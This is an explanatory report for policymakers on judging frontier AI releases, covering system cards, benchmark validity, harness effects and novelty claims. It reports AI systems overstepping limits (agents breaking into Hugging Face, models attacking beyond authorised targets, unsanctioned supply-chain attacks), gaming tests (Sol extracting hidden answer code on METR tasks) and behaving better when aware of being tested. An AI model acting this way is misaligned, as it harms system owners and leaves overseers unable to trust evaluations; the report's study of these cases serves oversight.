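# Evaluating Frontier AI Model Releases Without Specialist Technical Staff: Questions for Policymakers

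## What is released, what is published with it and who has to judge it

A frontier model is an artificial intelligence model that is among the most capable at the time. The best known, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are general-purpose models that write text and software, work through problems and operate other programs. The company that trains such a model, its developer, also decides when to release it, to whom, and what to publish about it. Legislators, their aides, regulators and public managers then have to judge what is new about the model, what could go wrong with it, and on what terms people may use it. They usually have nobody on staff who could test it.

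The set of frontier models changes quickly. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, counted seven in May 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By the summer, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports, the US administration had already delayed and then approved GPT-5.6. Statutes need a fixed threshold, and most base it on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, while California and New York set it ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Sexton reports that at least 30 models had crossed the lower threshold by June 2025, but only a handful had crossed the higher one. Because compute is a rough measure of the effort that went into a model and a poor guide to what the model can do, he wants definitions that regulators can adjust by capability.

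### The model, the product and the safeguards

The model itself is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Hardly anyone uses it on its own. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) repeats a common comparison of the model to an engine, which needs a chassis, wheels and steering before anyone can drive it. GPT-4o was a model, and most people used it through a product, ChatGPT. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Cowork are also products, of a kind known as agents. They let a model carry out a task over many steps, opening files and running programs, whereas a chat window only returns text. Sexton is firm that such tools are not frontier models, but his own list uses "ChatGPT-5.5" for the model that OpenAI announced as GPT-5.5, which suggests how easily model and product names are confused.

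Safeguards are measures that limit harm. Some are built into the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests. Others are part of the software and business practices around it, such as filters on inputs and outputs, identity checks, account monitoring and limits on who gets access.

A developer can change the model, the product or the safeguards without changing the others. It can put a new model behind a product whose name and screen stay the same. It can connect an existing model to a user's email, and so create a risk that tests in a chat window would not have revealed. It can loosen a filter for approved customers only. Releasing the weights for download (open weights) is a special case, because anyone who has the file can run the model without the developer's filters. When somebody tells an official that "the model" is safe or dangerous, the official can usefully ask which combination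 of model, product and safeguards they tested.

The US Senate restricts its staff's use of AI by product. NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most* (2026) reports that the sergeant at arms, who oversees cybersecurity in the chamber, lets staff use three chat products (Microsoft's, Google's and OpenAI's) but has authorised no agent tools. The rule keeps out software that can reach into Senate drives, shared folders and email by itself, whether it runs on a cheap model or an expensive one.

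### The vocabulary of the documents

An evaluation is any structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. It may be an exam, a simulated computer network to break into, or a week in which experts try to make the model misbehave. A benchmark is a narrower kind of evaluation that uses a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, so that testers can compare different models. Scale AI, a private company, published a benchmark called DualChem in October 2026 in partnership with the US government's AI testing centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), DualChem is meant to help government agencies determine the risk that models pose in chemistry.

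Take an invented benchmark of 500 chemistry questions on which a model gets 400 right. Its score is 80%. That is a fact about those 500 questions, under that scoring rule. It leaves open whether a person with bad intentions would get further with the model than with a textbook and a search engine. The difference between those two cases is uplift, and measuring it properly takes a comparison between people who have the model and people who don't. The score also depends on the software that the testers put around the model, including its tools, its memory and the number of attempts they allowed. The usual word for this is the harness. (Confusingly, as Sexton notes, people also use "harness" for products like Codex.)

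A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, written down in advance, at which the developer has promised stronger protection. For example, a threshold might be the ability to give a person with ordinary scientific training serious help towards a biological weapon. Capability thresholds are separate from the compute thresholds in the statutes. A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations can fall well short of every capability threshold, and a model trained with fewer can cross one. Crossing a capability threshold doesn't mean that the public product is dangerous to that degree, since the developer may have added safeguards in response. The risk that remains after those safeguards is called the residual risk, and it usually matters more than the raw ability for a decision about use.

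### What arrives with a release

A major release comes with some or all of the documents below, often on different web pages and not always on the same day.

| Document | Who writes it | What it is for | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | The developer, for customers and the press | To present the model, its price and its availability | Tests that went badly; tasks on which the older model did as well |
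| Table of scores | The developer, mostly from its own test runs | To compare the model with its predecessor and its rivals | Test conditions, margins of error, less flattering benchmarks |
| System card | The developer's research and safety staff | To report this model's tests, risks and safeguards | Raw results; dangers the developer did not test for; changes after release |
| Frontier safety framework | The developer, as standing policy | To set out which dangers it tests for and what it will do at each threshold | Results for any particular model |
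| Risk report | The developer, where it publishes one | To argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, for one model or several | Details withheld for security or commercial reasons; the opposing case |
| Outside evaluator's report | A government institute, research group or private firm | To check particular claims or dangers independently | Whatever lay outside the evaluator's access, time or brief |

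Most officials first learn of a release through press coverage of the developer's announcement and its table of scores. Both are sales documents. The scores may be accurate, but the developer chose which ones to publish, and readers can't see what it left out.

The main document to judge is the system card. Sidhpurwala and colleagues sort the contents of these cards into four kinds: the system's intended and ruled-out uses, details of the model and its data, test results, and known limitations and biases. In 2025, OpenAI's card for GPT-5 included tests by two outside research organisations, METR and Apollo. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.1 that year included safety tests in line with the company's frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. Microsoft publishes similar material as "Transparency Notes" and Google as "model cards". Meta published 22 "system cards", but these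 mostly explain how Facebook and Instagram rank what users see.

Because there is no standard format, if a topic is missing from one company's card, the company may not have tested it, or it may have put the results in another document. An aide should ask whether the developer reported it elsewhere before concluding that it wasn't tested. Sidhpurwala and colleagues also want cards to include a running log of flaws reported and fixed, and a record of where the training data came from. They work at the software company Red Hat and are promoting their own format, but the complaint is fair, because a card that describes a product at release won't help much if the product changes a month later.

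It helps to read the card alongside the framework. In the card, the developer may state that a model "did not reach" a threshold, but the threshold is defined in the framework, and a lax or vague one makes the finding less informative. Since the developer wrote both documents and can revise the framework between releases, it also helps to check the framework's date and version. A risk report, if there is one, should connect the two by explaining why the developer thinks release is acceptable given the model's abilities and safeguards. An official with time for only one argument should probably read that explanation.

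Outside evaluators don't always publish their own reports, and often the public learns of their findings only through the developer's card. Transformer reported that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models both listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK's AI Security Institute, but none found by its American counterpart. Readers can't tell from the cards alone whether the American centre found nothing or found something that wasn't published.

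### The officials and their means

Few of the people who receive these documents have help with them. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is*, reported in October that no member of the US House of Representatives appears to employ anyone who works only on AI. Staff who cover AI also cover other subjects. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, is now recruiting a dedicated AI staffer for the Congress that begins in January 2027.

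Irwin's count covers members' personal staff, but Congress has technologists elsewhere. TechCongress is a fellowship that places technologists on Capitol Hill. Its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) counts 35 former fellows working as congressional staff, including a technical adviser to the Senate's homeland security committee, and its *Where They're Serving* lists 15 new fellows for 2026. Together, that makes about 50 people for 535 members, and they work on export controls, energy and data privacy as well as AI.

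Six of the biggest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, or roughly 350 people, according to Max Moran (2026) in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, who takes the figure from the campaign group Issue One. Moran's article is an opinion piece arguing for more congressional staff. Those lobbyists also work on issues such as taxes and antitrust, so the ratio overstates the companies' advantage over Congress on AI, but they almost certainly have one. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes company-sponsored briefings taking the place of independent advice.

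Fewer figures are available outside Congress. Transformer counted 1,346 AI bills introduced by legislators in 48 US states in the first part of 2026. The newsletter State of the Art cites a National Conference of State Legislatures survey in which the share of legislative staff who use AI rose from 20% in 2024 to 44% in 2025, while the number of legislatures with a formal policy on its use stayed flat. For federal agencies, PYMNTS reported that members of a congressional panel had raised the loss of nearly 500 federal technology employees. That figure comes from a political dispute and doesn't show how many of those employees could have assessed a model.

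An official without specialist technical staff can often leave a model release alone. This is reasonable if the model is a modest improvement on one already in use and no decision before the official depends on it, as long as the official chooses this deliberately.

Policymakers can ask questions without technical staff, as long as they know precisely what is missing. In June 2026 Budd (2026), a US senator, wrote to two White House officials about reports that someone had directed the government's testing centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. He didn't need to understand the tests to see that Congress would miss the results. Policymakers can also write to the developer. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* describes two letters that OpenAI's chief executive received in September, after the company's agents had broken into the systems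 of the AI firm Hugging Face. Senator Richard Blumenthal asked for information, and Senator Josh Hawley gave notice that a subcommittee he oversees was investigating. A subcommittee can then hold a hearing and ask the same questions in public.

Managers and legislative offices can also set terms for how their own staff use a model, as the Senate's sergeant at arms did. This is the one power that nearly every official has. To use it, an official only has to decide whether the office should use a particular product for a particular purpose with particular data, not whether the model is safe for the world at large.

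Some parts of the executive can go much further, as the Commerce Department did in 2026 when it used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. According to Transformer, the decision came out of a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the evaluations of the government's own testing centre seem to have had little influence on it. Non-specialists therefore still made the judgement, even though the government had its own specialists.

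The last option is to refer the matter to a technical body. The testing centre, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is the obvious choice, but AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* calls it "tiny" and confirms that it has stopped publishing its research. Congress has two broader services. The science and technology team of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, gave over 90 technical consultations in 2024. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) says the team had 49 people in 2019 and projects 175 for 2025, but a year later Transformer reported only "more than 100", so the team may not have grown as projected. The Congressional Research Service gave congressional offices 75,000 custom responses in the 2024 financial year. However, First Branch Forecast's *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information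 Problem* warns that its managers have for years discouraged analysts from reaching conclusions. An aide who sends it a system card may get back a good description but no judgment. It would be better to ask something specific, such as which of the developer's claims anyone else has checked.

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to handle this kind of request, and defunded it in 1995 after it had produced some 750 reports. A bipartisan House bill of 29 October 2026 would revive it. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office* reports that individual members could then send the office technical questions and get a response within 14 days. FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* points out that the bill does not specify an amount of funding. Similar bills in earlier Congresses did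 not advance.

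## Checking whether a test supports the capability claimed

A developer's announcement usually pairs scores with descriptions of what the model can do, and the descriptions often cover much more than the tests do. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, its table of scores listed 87% for "graduate-level reasoning", measured with GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Reuel (2025), in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, pointed out that one reader might take this figure to mean that Claude can write a research paper, and another that it can help with high-school homework, which are very different claims.

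Officials can deal with this kind of gap without running any tests. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, offers a three-step method. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind the brief, gives the definitions and worked cases.

### The three steps

The official first decides what the claim is about, states it in a full sentence, and then checks whether the evidence supports that sentence.

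The main question about what a claim covers is whether it concerns a criterion or a construct. A criterion is something testers can measure directly, such as a model's accuracy on the questions in a particular algebra textbook. A construct is an abstract quality, such as intelligence, reasoning or trustworthiness. Nobody can measure it directly, so testers have to choose something measurable to stand in for it, and that choice is open to dispute. The most attractive words in an announcement tend to name constructs.

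Announcements often put a number next to an adjective and leave the reader to connect them. Writing the claim out as a full sentence helps the reader check whether the number supports it. The brief's two examples are "model A can be used as a calculator" and "model A is intelligent". High marks on a standardised maths test are good evidence for the first claim but poor evidence for the second.

A claim about a model needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the test measured. Suppose a model solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The test measured a 75% success rate on those problems. The claim that the model can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook goes only a little beyond that result, since the two kinds of problem share techniques. A claim that it matches a human expert's mathematical reasoning needs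 much more evidence, because human reasoning also involves common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking, which the 20 problems barely test.

The official is judging validity, the technical term for how well the evidence supports an interpretation of a test result. Salaudeen and colleagues quote the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". An official can therefore accept a benchmark as sound and still reject what the developer concludes from it.

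### Five kinds of validity

The method breaks the review into five questions, which the authors take from a century of work on testing people.

A test has content validity if it covers all the relevant cases. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), in which 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks, describes how some benchmarks fall short by reusing questions from the AIME, an American maths exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict how well a language model will handle large, awkward numbers.

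Criterion validity is the extent to which a test's scores agree with, or predict, a result people already have reason to trust. Colleges use SAT scores partly because the scores predict students' later grades. A hospital that bought a diagnostic assistant because of its GPQA score would have no such evidence unless someone had checked that models with higher GPQA scores also diagnose patients better.

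A test has construct validity if it measures the whole of the abstract ability in question and nothing else. This has three parts. The test should contain the components that the ability is supposed to have (structural validity), its results should agree with those of other tests of the same ability (convergent validity), and they should not simply reflect something else, such as memory (discriminant validity). GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths problems, shows how a test can fall short on the last part. Its creators presented it as a test of reasoning, but said that the problems also require reading comprehension. Bean and colleagues report that scores drop significantly on newly written questions of the same type, probably because models had seen the originals in training and were partly recalling the answers.

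External validity is the extent to which a result holds in other settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, provides an example. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have come across old flaws in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 flaws of the previous three months, all in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra scored 39% on this version. OpenAI says some of those 20 flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules, so the drop may overstate the problem. Even so, it would have been wrong to conclude from the 100% that Astra could exploit any known flaw, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both figures.

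Consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on a test's scores. Results may systematically disadvantage some group, or developers may start to train for the test. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings heavier obligations. If those benchmarks don't track danger, regulators will impose the obligations on harmless models and exempt harmful ones. Some theorists, including Borsboom, hold that consequences are separate from validity, but officials have to consider them either way.

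An official rarely needs to give all five questions equal weight. If the claim is about exactly what the test measured, coverage and setting matter most. If the claim is about something else that can be measured, the official needs evidence that the score predicts it. Only a claim about an abstract quality requires the full argument about constructs, which is by far the hardest for a developer to make.

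### Three claims from one science test

The paper's main worked example is GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, all written by experts. People who held or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes found afterwards. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, with free use of the web and more than half an hour per question. An early system based on GPT-4 got 39%. GPQA's creators said they built it to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

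The narrowest claim, that a high-scoring model can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those three sciences, mostly holds. Experts wrote the questions, and the gap between experts and outsiders indicates that they require specialist knowledge. Nobody had mapped the coverage of subfields, so it may be uneven. The two Stanford documents differ on external validity. Salaudeen and colleagues write in the brief that GPQA results generalise to other graduate-level assessments, but in the paper they call this "unverified" because nobody had compared GPQA with other multiple-choice science tests. The paper's version is more careful, and under it the narrow claim still holds for questions like those in the set.

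GPQA does not provide enough evidence to claim that the model can answer graduate-level questions across specialised science. It has no questions on medicine or engineering. Its multiple-choice format may also reward recognising the right answer, while a working scientist has to produce one. Stronger evidence would include more subjects, open-ended questions and a comparison with real graduate exams.

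By nearly every criterion, GPQA scores don't support a claim of general reasoning ability. The test can't separate reasoning from memory of scientific facts. Nobody had compared its scores with those from tests built to measure reasoning, such as the logic questions on American law-school entrance exams. General reasoning ought to carry over to puzzles, proofs and legal arguments, but GPQA includes none of these.

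### Astra's 96%

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a smaller set of questions than the one above. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the documentation for a widely used version of the test, lists 198 questions in Diamond, so Astra got about 190 right. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of models, describes Diamond as a higher-quality, challenging subset.

The experts' 65% is their score on the full 448 questions, and a subset picked for quality may be easier or harder for them, so Astra's 96% doesn't show that it beats PhDs by 31 points. LabIndex, a website that collects scores, lists 65% for experts in its entry on the Diamond set but also puts a 94.3% model 24 points ahead of them, which implies that the experts got about 70%. An aide using a human comparison should ask which people answered which questions.

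The narrow claim holds up well. Astra can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry about as well as the answer key allows. LabIndex attributes to Epoch an estimate that 5 to 10% of the questions are themselves invalid, which would put the practical ceiling near 95%. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page records that this testing company has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores have bunched at the top. (The same page still describes the questions as requiring "deep reasoning".)

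OpenAI lists the score under "Academic" and doesn't call it reasoning. It makes bigger claims in the surrounding text, where it describes Astra as "a major advance for scientific discovery" and part of "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". The official can check these claims against other rows of OpenAI's table.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | Terminal-Bench Science | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index |
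|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 64.6% | 57.2% | 61.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.3% | not given | not given | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | 22.4% | not given | 60.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 52.6% | 65.0% | 65.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7% | 30.0% | 63.6% | 63.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | 21.4% | 63.8% | 62.1 |

Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 have the same GPQA score, yet one gets 52.6% on Terminal-Bench Science and the other 30.0%. Sol is within two points of Astra on GPQA but 42 points behind it on Terminal-Bench Science. So among current models, an official can infer almost nothing from a GPQA score about how a model will do on a different kind of scientific task. This may be more because the GPQA scores all lie within four points of one another than because of the questions themselves. Differences in test setup and chance make such small gaps even less informative. The effect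 on a purchasing or policy decision is the same whatever the cause.

The claim about intelligence has weaker support. The only row with "Intelligence" in its name is a composite of many tests, including GPQA, and Astra ranks fourth of the six models on it. OpenAI therefore needs other evidence for its superlative. The ranking doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 is more intelligent, though, because the composite is also only a proxy for an abstract quality.

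For scientific discovery, OpenAI offers stronger evidence than a multiple-choice score. It published proofs about the gaps between prime numbers, one of which lowers a known bound from 240 to 186, and it credits Astra with helping to establish the result. A new proof is itself a discovery, so the proofs support the claim fairly directly for mathematics, though neither is evidence about biology or chemistry. The official would still want to know how much the human mathematicians contributed and whether anyone outside the company has checked the proofs.

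### An illustration with a safety claim

Salaudeen and colleagues say their method can also be used for claims about risk, but their brief covers only capability claims. The following application to a safety claim is this report's own illustration.

Alignment is a hard construct to define, but it roughly means that a model does what its developer and users intend and stays within what they have authorised. Bean and colleagues found that alignment benchmarks often target qualities whose definitions are contested, such as "harmlessness".

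OpenAI's announcement makes two different claims about Astra's alignment. The opening line calls Astra the world's most aligned model, a comparison with every competitor. Further down, the announcement calls it "our most aligned model", a comparison with OpenAI's own earlier products. OpenAI's first piece of evidence is a test it built after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible hacking task and records whether it attacks anything beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the public product, attacked something beyond the target 48% of the time, and Astra never did.

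That supports the narrow claim that Astra kept to its target in this test and Sol often didn't. OpenAI has more evidence for the claim about its own models, including lower rates of false statements and of unsafe actions when operating a computer. OpenAI also reports in its system card that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. That is fairly broad coverage. There is much less evidence for the claim about the whole world. Only one row in the announcement's alignment table includes other companies' models, and it is an internal OpenAI test. Astra misbehaved in 2.4% of cases in that test, compared with 9.5% for the best of three Claude models.

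It is also unclear how far the results hold outside the tests. OpenAI acknowledges in the card that "evaluation awareness" limits what the results show about other settings. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in actual use. On 28 September, the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in its own simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

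The tests differ, so both results can be right. But they concern the same quality and point in opposite directions, so "most aligned" is too broad a summary of either. An official can see this without knowing which test is better. This matters in practice because OpenAI tells customers that they can "delegate tasks with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". An agency that dropped human sign-off because of the 0% result would be relying on one kind of task in one company's test.

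### What the method asks of an official

The method has weaknesses. Salaudeen and colleagues grade each GPQA claim on each kind of validity as reasonable, doubtful or insufficient. They call these grades "subjective", and two careful officials could fill in the same grid differently. "Reasonable" means only that the benchmark deals with the obvious risks. They considered only the evidence in the original GPQA paper, and they warn that no checklist can settle whether a claim is valid.

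Experts also disagree when they assess the same paper. In the review by Bean and colleagues, a second expert repeated the assessment for 46 of the papers. Agreement between the two assessments averaged 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The experts answered different questions from the Stanford group's, but many of their questions concerned the same issues of definition, coverage and evidence.

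Construct validity is the hardest part for a non-specialist. To show that a test measures reasoning and not memory, researchers use statistical techniques such as factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying abilities behind many scores. They also need an agreed account of how abilities such as memory, logic and scientific reasoning relate to one another and to what testers can measure. Psychologists have developed such accounts for human intelligence, but according to Salaudeen and colleagues, nobody has an explicit one for AI, so a specialist on the staff couldn't settle the question either. The other steps are easier. Deciding what a claim is about and writing it down takes careful reading. Judging whether a test covers the relevant cases takes knowledge of the work in question, and a benefits manager knows more about benefit claims than the developer does.

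Officials could also misuse the five questions to dismiss every advance, because hardly any benchmark could justify a word like "reasoning". An unsupported claim may still be true. GPQA's failure to show general reasoning is not evidence that a model lacks it, and an office that planned as if it were would, like the developers, be concluding more than the test supports.

The best response to these weaknesses is to have the developer, rather than the official, supply the argument. Salaudeen and colleagues propose that before anyone deploys an AI system in a critical area such as health care, the developer should have to state which capability claims its evaluations are meant to support and why those evaluations are valid evidence. The developer has the data and staff to do this. A legislature could make it a legal duty, an agency could make it a condition of purchase, and anyone else can request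 it by letter.

Developers won't always have a ready answer when asked whether a test supports the capability they claim. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that each presented a benchmark, and only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The sample comes from academic conferences up to 2024 and leaves out tests that companies build and publish on their own, which might be better or worse. A developer that uses a benchmark from these papers will often have to write its own justification for the test.

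It will also write it in its own favour, and an official without technical staff may not spot a bad argument that is well put. Even so, a written claim is easier to deal with than an adjective. The developer has to narrow it or defend it, and the official can send that one sentence to a technical body for checking. A letter to the developer might ask:

- Which sentences in your announcement does this test support, and which go beyond it?
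- What would a user in our field need the model to do that the test leaves out?
- Has anyone compared the score with results on the real task, and who did the comparison?
- What could raise the score without raising the ability, such as questions the model had already seen in training?
- What decisions should nobody base on this score?

How strong the evidence must be depends on what could go wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues would accept fairly light evidence of reasoning for a model used in a puzzle game, but for medical triage they want strict conditions and independent replication of the results.

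## Checking whether a score shows something new

A score can be valid without showing anything new. An earlier model may have done just as well, or the developer may have changed the test conditions while the ability stayed much the same. An official therefore has to work out what kind of change a release brings, and whether the developer obtained the old and new scores in the same way.

### Four kinds of novelty

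A release can bring a new ability, higher reliability, a lower price or wider availability. A model has a new ability if it can do something that no earlier model could do at all. It is more reliable if, for example, it succeeds nine times in ten at something its predecessor managed five times in ten. A lower price gives an existing ability to people who couldn't afford it, and wider availability gives it to people who had no access, perhaps because the developer had approved only a few customers.

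Benchmark tables cover the first two but mostly don't separate them. They leave out price and availability, which can matter more to an official worried about misuse. For example, scores stay the same when a dangerous ability once limited to a few dozen approved laboratories becomes available to anyone with a laptop.

The "time horizon" published by the research organisation METR makes it easy to confuse ability with reliability. METR's testers record how long skilled people need for each of a set of software tasks, then estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A horizon of 12 hours means the model has an even chance of completing a job that takes a person 12 hours. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, it does not measure how long the model can keep running. An even chance of success may be alarming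 if the user is a hacker, but too low to be useful in a payroll office. METR has also published figures for 80% success. *Against the METR graph*, a critical opinion piece by Witkin, notes that these rise at a similar rate but are much lower.

Some of GPT-6 Astra's improvement seems to have been in reliability. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave it almost the same overall score as GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced. But according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the rate of hallucination (made-up answers) on the company's knowledge test fell from 92% to 51%. Astra's list price is two and a half times Sol's, but a task at maximum effort costs only about 75% more, so an agency comparing prices should ask for the cost per finished task.

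### What was new about DeepSeek R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a "reasoning" model, which writes out its working before it answers. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) reports that R1 scored about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning and maths tests. By that measure R1 had no new ability, since o1 was already on sale.

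R1's price and availability were new. Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* puts R1 at 90% cheaper than o1 for similar quality. DeepSeek also released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and build on them, but it did not release the training data. It described its training method in unusual detail. The method relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and is rewarded for right answers. Within five days, a group in Hong Kong had used a similar approach on a far smaller model, with only 8,000 maths problems, and raised its score on a competition exam from 16.7% to 33.3%. DeepSeek's underlying design was less surprising, since the "mixture of experts", which divides a model into specialised parts, goes back at least to a Google translation system of 2020.

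Investors reacted mainly to the cost. The press had reported a training cost of about $5.6 million, and if a leading model could be trained for that little, developers might need far fewer of Nvidia's chips. On 27 January Nvidia lost $589 billion, or 18%, of its market value, and its shares rose about 9% the next day. President Trump called the release "a wake-up call for our industries", but also saw it as positive because companies could spend less and hopefully get the same result.

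The $5.6 million figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model on which it then built R1. DeepSeek published the report in December 2024, a month before R1. The company had used 2,048 Nvidia chips for 2.788 million chip-hours and assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which gives $5.576 million. DeepSeek stated in the report that this figure left out earlier research and experiments. It also left out the purchase of hardware, and Mok estimates that one batch of 10,000 older chips would have cost close to $80 million. Unnamed experts told Reuters that the earlier stages could have cost more than $1 billion.

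None of this made the figure false, and Mok found no substantive evidence against it. The mistake was comparing the rental cost of one successful training run with what American companies were spending on chips and data centres, which also serve customers after training. An aide could have caught this in January 2025 by checking DeepSeek's own report, which explained what the $5.6 million paid for.

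Some officials had to decide whether their staff could use DeepSeek. The House of Representatives told its offices that DeepSeek was under review and not authorised for official use, and the US Navy banned it. DeepSeek's privacy policy stated that it stored users' information in China, so neither had to settle whether R1 was as good as o1. Both decisions were about the app. Data was handled differently when people ran the downloaded weights on their own machines, and according to Mercer and colleagues, the app's political censorship also seemed to be absent there.

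### What makes two scores comparable

A claim of new ability or higher reliability usually rests on two scores, one for the new model and one for an older model or a rival. The scores are comparable if the tasks, harness, effort and scoring rule were the same. Effort covers how much computing the model may use on an answer and how many attempts it gets. For example, an early version of R1 scored 71.0% on the 2024 AIME, an American maths exam, but 86.7% under majority voting, where the model answers each question many times and only its most common answer counts.

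ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find the goal by trial and error, and the score depends on how few actions it needs compared with human testers. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The scores came from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that the developer designed for its own model. Astra's features preserve its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense the record when it gets long. The table compares these scores with those of the older model, Sol.

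| Model | Games | Harness | Reasoning effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Standard | not stated | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Standard | maximum | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's own settings | maximum | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | low | 17.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | maximum | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | none | 96.7% |
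| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | high | 99.9% |

Much of the press, including TNW in its launch coverage, as it admits, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. In the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, so the advance is smaller than reported but still very large. The correction could easily have erased the advance altogether. Astra with its reasoning switched off scored 34 points higher with the Adapter than Astra at maximum effort did in the Standard harness. A reader who knew only those two scores would have credited the model with an improvement that came from the software around it.

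OpenAI has a fair argument for its own settings. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published five weeks before the Astra launch, explains that the Standard harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. ChatGPT and Codex keep the reasoning. ARC Prize replies in effect that only a shared interface allows a fair comparison between companies, and it now publishes both results. An agency choosing between suppliers should look at the Standard figures. For an agency that already uses OpenAI's products, the Adapter is closer to what its staff will have. Astra's 99.9% is not unique under either harness, since TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level in a harness Nvidia built.

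The comparison with humans needs the same care. OpenAI estimates from the human testers' records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, so ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve all the environments doesn't mean that an ordinary person would score 100%. ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but declined to claim that Astra matches human learning in general.

Scoring rules can make an even bigger difference than harnesses. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR had to decide what to do with such attempts, and worked out the time horizon in three ways:

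| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust, so a headline reporting just one would have misled readers. The first probably understates what Sol can do, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut hadn't been available. The last includes credit for work Sol didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, and judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

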